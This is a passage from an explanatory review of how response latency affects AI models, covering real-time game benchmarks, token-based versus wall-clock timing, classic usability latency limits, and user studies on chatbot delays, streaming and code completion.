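| Qwen3-32B | 53.8% | 16.7% | 4 | 9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 50.0% | 41.8% | 5 | 6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.5% | 57.1% | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.0% | 45.3% | 7 | 5 |
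| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 23.1% | 72.8% | 8 | 2 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 14.3% | 33.7% | 9 | 7 |

The correlation between the two rankings is −0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. Among these models, success in turn-based play does not predict success in real time. The win rates are harder to compare because each version also included other opponents.

The two Qwen3-30B models are the clearest case because they have the same size and design. The Thinking version, which reasons at length, did better with unlimited time, but the Instruct version, which answers directly, did much better in real time. In a separate comparison, the Instruct version took 492 actions per game, while the Thinking version took 95.

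Skipping long reasoning is not enough to do well, however. Kimi-K2-Instruct skips it and did badly in both versions. The provider's hardware matters too. Li, Chen and colleagues attribute part of GLM-4.6's success to a highly optimized service, but their rankings list no response times, so a reader can't tell how much of each result is due to the model.

Pan and colleagues' RealtimeBench is a set of 180 tasks in six games. When the games paused for each response, GPT-6.1 Sol beat Jev, the fast decision model from *System1-Arena*, in five of the six. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 1.5 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.5. GPT-6.1 Sol took an average of 19 seconds per response, long enough for the snake in the earlier example to move 28 times.

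The fastest model, JevK5 4B, responded in 0.25 seconds and scored 7.4, while StartLux 27B took 0.82 seconds and had the highest score, 16.6.

A slow model can still help if it works between games. Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol study Jev's failures, test corrections in paused games and write instructions for Jev to follow. After two rounds of this, Jev's average rose from 13.5 to 24.2, although GPT-6.1 Sol took no part in the live games.

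### Late actions and wrong ones

A low real-time score can mean that a model was too slow or that it chose badly. Running the same tasks with the clock paused helps to separate the two. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a different benchmark with a similar name, did this with 50 tasks, such as winning an online auction or steering a snake. At high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 completed 70% of the tasks with the clock paused and 14% in real time. Lateness and stale information therefore account for most of its real-time failures, but it failed 30% of the tasks even with the clock paused.

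With the clock paused, higher reasoning effort helped all six models that the researchers tested this way. In real time, however, it cut GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 16% to 8%. In one board game with a ten-second limit per move, Gemini 3.8 Flash noted the limit, kept rechecking its coordinates and answered after 12.5 seconds.

Testers can also classify individual failures by cause. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) calls a failure a logic error if the model's own action caused it, and a real-time error if the world changed while the model did nothing. In Frogger, where a frog crosses a busy road, the model makes a logic error if it moves the frog in front of a visible car, and a real-time error if a car hits the frog while the model is still deciding.

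Researchers trained one small model, Qwen3-4B, in several ways. A version trained on a paused game made no logic errors in the final test, but cars hit it while it was thinking. A version that always had to act within a fixed number of tokens was never late, but it made more wrong moves as that number fell. To improve, the first version would have to decide faster, and the second would have to make better decisions within its token limit.

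### How fast the world should move

In a real-time test, the tester still has to decide how much a second of waiting matters, and does so by setting how fast the world changes. If it changes slowly enough, every model finishes before anything happens and the test measures only accuracy. Even the best plan comes too late when the world changes fast enough.

Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) show how much this choice affects scores in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*. Their Real-Time Reasoning Gym contains three games that advance after a fixed number of tokens, whether or not the model has finished. The planning agent uses DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, and the reactive agent uses DeepSeek-V3, which answers quickly. A third system, AgileThinker, runs both at once and lets the quick model read the slow one's unfinished reasoning. The table gives average scores over the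 three games, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Tokens per step of the game | Planning agent | Reactive agent | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| 16,000 | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.58 |

The planning agent did better than the reactive one at 32,000 tokens per step but worse at 8,000, so testing only one of these budgets would determine which agent looked preferable. The crossover point also differs between games. At 16,000 tokens, the planning agent was far ahead in a road-crossing game but already behind in Snake.

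Schneider and colleagues also varied the pace and found an even sharper change. The table shows how often each version of their model won a Frogger task not seen in training.

| Tokens per step | Trained on a paused game | Trained with a fixed token limit | Trained on a game that gradually sped up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 49.2% | 97.2% | 94.6% |
| 200 | 8.0% | 27.8% | 91.8% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 27.3% | 88.3% |
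| 50 | 0.0% | 24.2% | 69.3% |

The fixed limit looks slightly better than gradual training at 400 tokens per step, but gradual training wins more than three times as often at 200.

**Faster hardware.** Varying the pace also shows how a result would change on other hardware. What matters in these games is how far the world moves during one decision:

steps per decision = response time ÷ length of one step

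A model that takes one second to respond in a game with half-second steps misses two steps per decision, as would a model that takes half a second in a game running twice as fast. A reader whose hardware is twice as fast can therefore use the model's score at half the game speed, as long as the whole response time halves and not just the time spent generating tokens. Pan and colleagues ran their games at normal, 1.5 times and double speed, so their results suggest how models would do on slower services. Scores mostly fell as the games sped up.

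Li, Wang and Ramanan could simulate different hardware by assigning a detector a response time and calculating when its outputs would appear, instead of timing it. This let them test hypothetical machines, and they found that even unlimited graphics cards would raise their best score only from 17.8 to 20.3. Testers of language models could do the same to find out how much a faster server would help before paying for one.

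A driving test can take its pace from real traffic, but the tester has to choose the pace of a game or simulated website. Human results provide a check on that choice. In Tang and colleagues' study, 27 people using a mouse and keyboard completed 72% of the games but only 7.3% of the web tasks, compared with 52.2% of the web tasks for GPT-6 Astra. The researchers suggest that people needed more time to understand unfamiliar rules, but the low human score may also mean that the web tasks ran faster than many real websites would require.

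### Counting tokens instead of seconds

Wen and colleagues measure time in tokens so that others can repeat their tests on any hardware. They checked this against real time using DeepSeek's service, where a token took about 0.047 seconds. At that rate, a step of 8,000 tokens lasts about six minutes, far longer than a step in any normal video game. AgileThinker still came first in all three games, so the comparison holds in real time, but the results don't show that these models could play at normal speed.

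A token clock is less suitable for comparing different models. Wen and colleagues warn against such comparisons because models divide text into tokens differently. The clock also assigns the same time per token to small and large models, although small models usually generate tokens faster, and it ignores prefill and network delays. It can't be used for decision models such as Jev if they don't report token counts.

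Tang and colleagues nevertheless compared six models using a token clock, which advanced one simulated second for every 64 tokens a model wrote. At high effort, Claude Opus 5 completed 14% of the tasks in real time, 30% on the token clock and 70% with the clock paused. Much of its difficulty therefore comes from how much it writes, and would remain on a faster service. At low effort, it completed 30% of the tasks at 32 tokens per simulated second and 62% when tokens took no time.

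The choice of clock matters most for models built for live voice and video. GPT-Realtime-2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live came third and joint fourth of the six models in real time at high effort, but fifth and sixth on the token clock. Tang and colleagues conclude that fast service may explain much of the two models' real-time ranking. The token clock is better for measuring how well these models use a limited number of tokens, but a company building a voice assistant should prefer real time, because its customers will get the fast service as well as the model.

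Existing tests of live assistants would not settle that company's choice. According to Tang and colleagues, they mostly measure how well a model follows a video stream, holds a conversation or handles interruptions, not whether a late action changes what happens next. An assistant that talks smoothly could still try to book a seat that someone else has already taken.

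## How waiting changes what people think and do

In the game Snake, a late turn kills the snake. But a person who waits ten extra seconds for a written answer usually gets the same answer, so the harm from the delay depends on how the person reacts. They may, for example, think less of the answer, lose their train of thought or give up on the next question.

### The limits of 0.1, 1 and 10 seconds

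Software designers often use three response-time limits that the usability consultant Jakob Nielsen popularized. A response within 0.1 seconds feels as if the user caused it directly, according to Nielsen's website UX Tigers. UChicago Web Dev's *Week 4*, a course page that quotes Nielsen, gives the other two limits. Up to about one second, users notice the delay but keep their flow of thought. After about ten seconds, they want to do something else while they wait.

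The usual source for these numbers is Miller (1968), *Response time in man-computer conversational transactions*, an essay written when users shared mainframes. Miller, a behavioural scientist at IBM, argued against a single limit for all responses. The essay distinguishes 17 kinds of response and proposes separate limits for most of them.

| What the user is waiting for | Miller's limit |
|---|---|
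| A sign that a key or switch has moved | 0.1 s |
| The next page of a text | 1 s |
| A stored record that the user looks up often | 2 s |
| The answer to a complex question | 4 s |
| The current status of an order | 7 to 10 s |
| The result of a short program the user has written | 15 s |

The complex question has a shorter limit than the order status, although it is more work for the computer. Miller gave it a shorter limit because the user has to keep more in mind while waiting for the answer. People also tolerate longer delays once they have finished a step and no longer need to remember as much.

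Miller expected users' efficiency to fall in sudden drops as waits grew longer. Once a user's attention has moved to something else, a 10-second wait may be no better than a one-minute wait. If a response will take more than 15 seconds, the system should let the user leave and collect the result later.

Some of these limits apply to parts of an answer. If a user asks about three products, Miller would accept one result every four seconds. A chatbot that streams its answer also delivers it in parts, so the time to first answer token matches these limits better than end-to-end time.

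The limits have little evidence behind them. Miller called them "the best calculated guesses" and wanted researchers to check them with skilled users doing real work. In *Magic numbers*, Dubuc (2018), an engineer at the Wikimedia Foundation, complains that neither Miller nor Nielsen ran experiments to establish them. Dubuc cites a later study in which 20 students began to notice a delay in a computer mouse at 34 to 137 milliseconds, with an average of 65. People who played action games tended to notice shorter delays. This result suggests that the limits vary with experience, although UX Tigers maintains that they stay the same because the human brain does.

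Miller also made the testable prediction that with slow systems "many inquiries will not be made", because people will settle for an answer instead of trying another idea.

### Waiting for a written answer

*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on what happens when a chatbot takes longer to start answering. The 240 participants, all adults in the United States, each completed three tasks with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some had creative tasks, such as inventing a slogan, and others had advice tasks, such as replying to a friend who wants to become an artist.

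The researchers assigned each participant a wait of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before the first token of every answer. The text then appeared at 25 tokens per second in all three groups, so only the initial wait differed.

| | 2 s | 9 s | 20 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughtfulness of the answers, out of 7 | 5.76 | 6.09 | 6.11 |
| Participants who noticed a delay | 27% | 66% | 82% |

The 2-second group rated the answers less thoughtful than the other two groups did, although the same model wrote them all. It also rated them less useful than the 9-second group did (6.19 versus 6.44). The researchers found no effect on the other five ratings, which included clarity and trust, or on how demanding the work felt.

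Participants' comments suggest a reason. Of the 140 who noticed a delay, about 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, while 45% said it made little or no difference. Some became uneasy at longer waits, and one person in the 20-second group wondered whether the internet connection had failed.

With seven ratings, some differences may be due to chance. Even if response time had no effect, seven independent tests at the usual 5% level would have a 30% chance (1 − 0.95⁷) of producing at least one false positive. Chance alone would produce differences in thoughtfulness as large as those in the study 0.7% of the time, and differences in usefulness 2.8% of the time, so the evidence for an effect on thoughtfulness is considerably stronger. The researchers also excluded 63 people whose typical wait was more than 20% longer than intended. If most of them came from one group,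 the groups were no longer fully comparable.

Response time had no detectable effect on what people did. All three groups sent similar numbers of prompts and copied text about equally often. But the researchers paid people to finish the tasks, so participants couldn't stop asking and leave, as they might at home.

The study could also have missed a modest effect. With about 80 people per group, and given how much individuals varied in their number of prompts, a difference between two groups had to reach about 0.8 prompts, or 14% of the average, to be distinguishable from chance. Twelve participants, seven of them in the 20-second group, did say they had changed how they worked because of the delay, for example by putting more into each prompt.

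### Waiting in a spoken conversation

In speech, delays made a worse impression. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Katebi and colleagues, 2025), 54 people talked to nine characters in virtual reality, including a shop clerk, a hotel receptionist and a museum guide. A language model wrote the characters' replies, and a speech program read them aloud. The characters began speaking 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds after the person finished.

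When nothing filled the silence, participants found characters less competent and less engaging if they took 6.5 seconds to reply rather than 1.5, and were less willing to talk to them again. After the experiment, 31 of the 54 participants chose a character with the shortest delay as their favourite, and 33 chose one with the longest delay as their least favourite. If delay had made no difference, each number would have been about 18.

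The paper concludes that delays above 4 seconds degrade the experience, but it tested only three delays. At 4 seconds, participants noticed that replies were slower than at 1.5 seconds, but their other ratings were not reliably lower. The decline could therefore begin anywhere in the range, so the 4-second threshold is only approximate.

The researchers also tried filling the delay. In some conversations the character touched its chin and said something like "Hmm, let's see", and in others a loading icon turned above its head. The gesture and phrase made 4- and 6.5-second replies seem faster, but didn't reliably improve the other ratings. The loading icon had no reliable effect on any rating.

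Several things could explain why a wait that seems thoughtful in writing is unpleasant in speech. In human conversation, the gap between speakers averages less than a second, and according to research that Maslych and colleagues cite, a pause of about five seconds can come across as a negative answer. Written chat has no such convention, and a user can reread the question while waiting. The tasks also differed, and people may expect a chatbot to think about career advice but not a waiter to think about a dinner voucher.

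Differences in experimental design may also explain part of the contrast. In the written study, each person experienced only one length of wait and had nothing to compare it with. In the virtual reality study, everyone experienced all three, which makes a slow character easier to notice. Neither experiment compared speech with writing directly, so it isn't clear how much each of these differences matters.

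Developers of voice services aim for much shorter delays than either experiment tested. *HEART* (2026), a benchmark for emotional support conversations, treats a median time to first token of about 500 milliseconds as a practical target. It notes that some slower models may give better support in writing but be unsuitable for live speech. The target is a design goal, not a measured limit of what callers will accept, and it covers only the language model, while listeners also wait for the rest of the system.

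### The same answer, streamed or shown at once

In ordinary use, the effect of waiting is hard to separate from the effect of the answer. Long answers take longer, hard questions tend to get long answers, and many of the slowest models are also among the best. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, dealt with this by finding cases where chance or a provider's workload changed the timing.

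The first case comes from compar:IA, a chatbot arena run by the French Ministry of Culture. Visitors send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the votes produce a ranking. To save money, compar:IA began storing answers in March 2026. If a visitor sent a prompt that the same model had recently answered, the site chose at random between requesting a new answer and replaying a stored one.

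The developers meant replays to look like normal streaming, with the text arriving in about fifteen pieces, but a server fault shortened the pauses between them. The median replay therefore filled its side of the screen in 0.3 seconds, while a new answer took 4.3. The site showed the two answers only after both models had begun, so a replay changed how the text appeared without letting the visitor start reading any earlier.

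Visitors preferred the streamed answers. Replays won 22% of the 474 decisive votes (those that weren't ties) between a replay and a new answer. After adjusting for the prompt, the pair of models and the week, Chen, Zhu and Zheng estimate that replaying an answer lowered its chance of winning a decisive vote by 25.8 percentage points.

Differences in wording don't explain the result. For 265 texts, the site had collected decisive votes on both a streamed and a replayed version. The same texts won 57% of these votes when streamed and 29% when replayed. This comparison is less strictly random than the draw itself, because the site had to stream each text to one visitor before it could replay it to another.

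Voters' reasons sound like judgments of the content. They were 21 points less likely to call a replayed answer complete, 13 points more likely to call it superficial, and 8 points more likely to call it incorrect. compar:IA's designers had expected visitors to find faster answers more reliable.

Part of the penalty came from the contrast with another answer that was still being written. Visitors gave a thumbs-up to 5.6% of answers when both were new. The rate was 3.0 points lower for a replay beside a new answer and 1.4 points lower for a replay beside another replay. Visitors therefore rated text that appeared all at once less favorably even when both answers appeared that way.

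One possible explanation is the *labor illusion*, a term from a 2011 study by Buell and Norton. As Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe the study, people valued a simulated travel or dating website more when they could watch it search than when it showed identical results at once. Even when people could watch the search, their ratings tended to fall as the wait grew from 10 to 60 seconds. A streamed answer may likewise look like more work than one that appears instantly.

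Another explanation is that readers follow text more easily when it appears gradually, but skim it when it arrives as a finished block. The votes fit both explanations. Chen, Zhu and Zheng suggest telling half of the readers that software sets the pace of the text regardless of how much work the model did. If those readers had a weaker preference for streaming than the others, that would point to the labor illusion.

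The draw applied only to repeated prompts, many of them short, such as a question about the capital of France. Ten prompts account for 62% of the answers in the sample, but the penalty is still 24.3 points without the prompt that received the most votes. The estimated penalty is 48 points for long answers and 19 for short ones, but these estimates are too uncertain to show that length matters. It is also unclear whether people would react the same way to answers to their own demanding questions.

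### What happens when a provider is slow

For their second case, Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 324,029 compar:IA conversations in which both answers were new. They first calculated how slow each answer was for its length:

slowness = ln(time taken ÷ time expected for that model, month and length)

The expected time also accounts for the length of the reasoning. An answer that takes twice as long as expected has a slowness of 0.69, and one that takes 2.7 times as long has a slowness of 1.

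An unusually slow answer may still differ from others in other ways, for example if its content was harder to produce. The researchers therefore also used congestion, which they measured by how slow the same model was for other visitors on the same day. Suppose a model normally takes 20 seconds to produce an answer of a certain length, but its answers to everyone else take 10% longer today. A visitor today will wait about 22 seconds, and the extra two seconds have nothing to do with the question. Comparing visitors on congested and uncongested days shows the effect of the wait, as long as congestion affects them only through the wait.

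Slower answers didn't gain votes. In the analysis using congestion, doubling the response time led to an estimated loss of 2 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 5.4 to a gain of 1.4. This rules out a large gain from slowness, but not a moderate loss. In an analysis that didn't account for which model was on the left, the estimated loss was more than twice as large and statistically significant.

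Slower answers reduced follow-up questions. On average, 23.1% of visitors asked a second question, and each doubling of the wait lowered this by about 1.3 percentage points. The estimate based on congestion is similar, at 1.4 points, but its 95% interval only just excludes zero. It is much less certain because congestion usually changed the wait by only about 10%.

The average drop of 1.3 points per doubling is concentrated in the slowest conversations. When the researchers divided the conversations into ten groups by slowness, the first eight had median waits of 10 to 40 seconds and almost the same rate of follow-up questions. The rate was 0.9 points lower in the ninth group, with a median wait of 55 seconds, and 3.6 points lower in the slowest, with a median of 111 seconds. On this site, going from 10 to 20 seconds therefore seems to reduce follow-up questions very little, while going from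 one minute to two seems to reduce them more than the average.

Congestion may have affected visitors in other ways. Answers contained slightly less reasoning on congested days. Until October 2026, a slow model could also hold up compar:IA's whole server, so some visitors may have left because the site itself was slow.

**Everyday use of ChatGPT.** People who visit an arena know they are testing models. The third case is WildChat, a collection of conversations from a website that offered free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to record them. Chen, Zhu and Zheng analysed 4,378,514 replies from April 2023 to July 2025. The median reply took 6 seconds.

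Researchers measured congestion by the hour and compared models that people were using in the same hour, so that a general lunchtime rush would not distort the result. Users sent another message after 39.2% of replies. When congestion lengthened a reply from 6 to 13 seconds, this share fell by about 1.2 percentage points. The estimated fall was nearly four times as large when the researchers compared replies sent to the same internet address.

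The effect is clearest for GPT-3.5, the oldest model in the data. For GPT-4 and later models, the estimate based on congestion has the opposite sign and is too uncertain to show an effect either way. In WildChat, unlike in compar:IA, most of the loss came between the fastest tenth of replies and the next tenth. Perhaps people used to replies within a few seconds notice smaller delays.

Both sets of data support Miller's prediction that people leave some questions unasked when a system is slow, but the data can't show how useful those questions would have been. Someone who stops asking may have lost patience or may already have had a good enough answer.

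### Code completion in daily work

Programmers who use code completion see suggestions as they type, so even a short delay can make a suggestion useless. Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Copilot Arena*, collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 users of an add-on that shows two models' suggestions together. Users accept one or ignore both. The longer a pair took to appear, the less likely users were to accept either suggestion.

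The researchers responded by choosing fast pairs of models more often, which cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds. The slow pairs may also have contained different models or longer suggestions, so comparing them with the fast pairs doesn't isolate the effect of waiting.

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a controlled test in which Microsoft replaced separate models with one that handles several kinds of edit. In the first phase, suggestions appeared 6.77% sooner, and the company found no significant decline in how many of them programmers accepted. The test can't show how much speed alone matters, because the model also changed and the gain in speed was small, only 68 milliseconds on a one-second wait.

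Waiting longer can even help if a suggestion would otherwise interrupt the user. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) reports that adding a fixed delay before suggestions raised the share that programmers accepted from 4.89% to 15.43%. In 1968, Miller similarly advised waiting two seconds before reporting a typing error so that the user could finish the thought.

But the number of accepted suggestions fell from 267 to 189, because the system made only 1,225 suggestions instead of 5,460. The two phases also ran one after the other and may have differed in length or in the work people were doing. The study supports choosing the right moment for a suggestion, which is easier with a fast model because its suggestions can be ready early and held until then.

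### Where the laboratory and the field disagree

| Study | What changed | Opinions | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | First token after 2, 9 or 20 s | Answers seemed more thoughtful after 9 and 20 s | No change detected |
| Maslych and colleagues | Spoken reply after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 s | Agents seemed less competent after 6.5 s | Not compared |
| compar:IA, replays | Answer appeared in 0.3 s instead of 4.3 s | Far fewer votes | No change detected |
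| compar:IA, slow providers | Whole answer took longer | No gain in votes detected | Fewer follow-up questions |
| WildChat | Whole reply took longer | No ratings | Fewer further messages |

In both the written experiment and the replays, a chatbot that answered very quickly made a worse impression than a slower version. The experiment shortened the wait before the first word, while the replays sped up the text that followed.

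A longer wait made answers seem more thoughtful in the laboratory but didn't win votes on the compar:IA arena. The arena's layout may explain the difference. The site shows both answers only after both models have begun, so visitors wait equally long for the first words of each. Any credit for the pause would go to both answers and cancel out in the vote.

The laboratory and compar:IA results on behaviour may differ partly because the laboratory waits were shorter. In the laboratory's slowest group, a 500-token answer would have finished after about 40 seconds, 20 for the initial wait and 20 for the text. Most of the drop in follow-up questions on compar:IA came at longer waits than that. With 80 people per group, the laboratory study could also have missed a drop as small as the one on compar:IA.

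In a laboratory, researchers can assign waits at random and ask participants what they thought of them, but the participants have agreed to stay until the end. Field data show when people leave of their own accord, but researchers have to infer the cause from congestion and can't ask visitors why they never sent a second question. Field data are better for predicting whether customers will keep using a slow service. A company designing a voice assistant has to rely more on the virtual-reality study, even though its participants were mostly students.

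**Slowing answers down on purpose.** Tan and colleagues suggest that developers of writing or research tools might deliberately pace their answers, though they warn that a pause staged to look like thinking could deceive users. A delay is also no evidence that an answer is right, so it gives users no good reason to trust the answer more. The evidence for adding delays is weak. The gain was a third of a point on a seven-point scale, for answers that were no better. On compar:IA, longer waits did not win answers more votes, and they reduced follow-up questions.

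The case for showing stored answers at a readable pace is stronger, since the text would start at once and the delay would be a few seconds. Very fast services may also have to choose whether to slow the display. At the 1,851 tokens per second that Artificial Analysis listed for Cerebras in August, a 500-token answer takes 0.27 seconds to write, about as long as a compar:IA replay. Nobody has shown that visitors would also mark down an answer written that fast, but an arena that includes such services should check whether they do.

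### Why votes can't replace a measure of time

Response time affects people's opinions, so their votes may already reflect it, but there are two reasons to measure it separately.

How an answer is delivered affects users' votes, but not in a way that reflects the value of their time. Suppose two models are equally good, but the site replays a fifth of one model's answers from storage and none of the other's. At a penalty of 25.8 points per replay, the first model's share of decisive votes would fall from 50% to about 45%. It would rank lower because the site's storage policy made some of its answers appear faster.

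The second problem is that a vote only compares two answers. If two models both take 80 seconds to answer instead of 20, neither gains an advantage, so the votes stay the same. But at the average rate on compar:IA, with that extra minute of waiting, 2.6 fewer visitors in every hundred would ask a second question.

An arena can avoid the first problem by delivering all answers in the same way, but this makes the second one worse. Copilot Arena holds back the faster suggestion until the slower one is ready, so that speed doesn't influence the choice. A programmer who gets tired of waiting and keeps typing votes for neither, so the delay doesn't lower the slower model's ranking. The method is right for comparing code quality, but it removes almost all information about speed.

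Chen, Zhu and Zheng recommend reporting how often people ask follow-up questions alongside the votes. This would reveal some of the harm from waiting, but people also stop asking when the first answer was good enough, so a better model could have a lower rate. The rate also doesn't measure how much harm a delay does, because the value of a lost question is unknown. A buyer who wants to weigh accuracy against speed would still have to estimate the harm from each second of waiting. Timing the answers in seconds avoids these difficulties, and an arena can do it without asking visitors for anything, as compar:IA already does.
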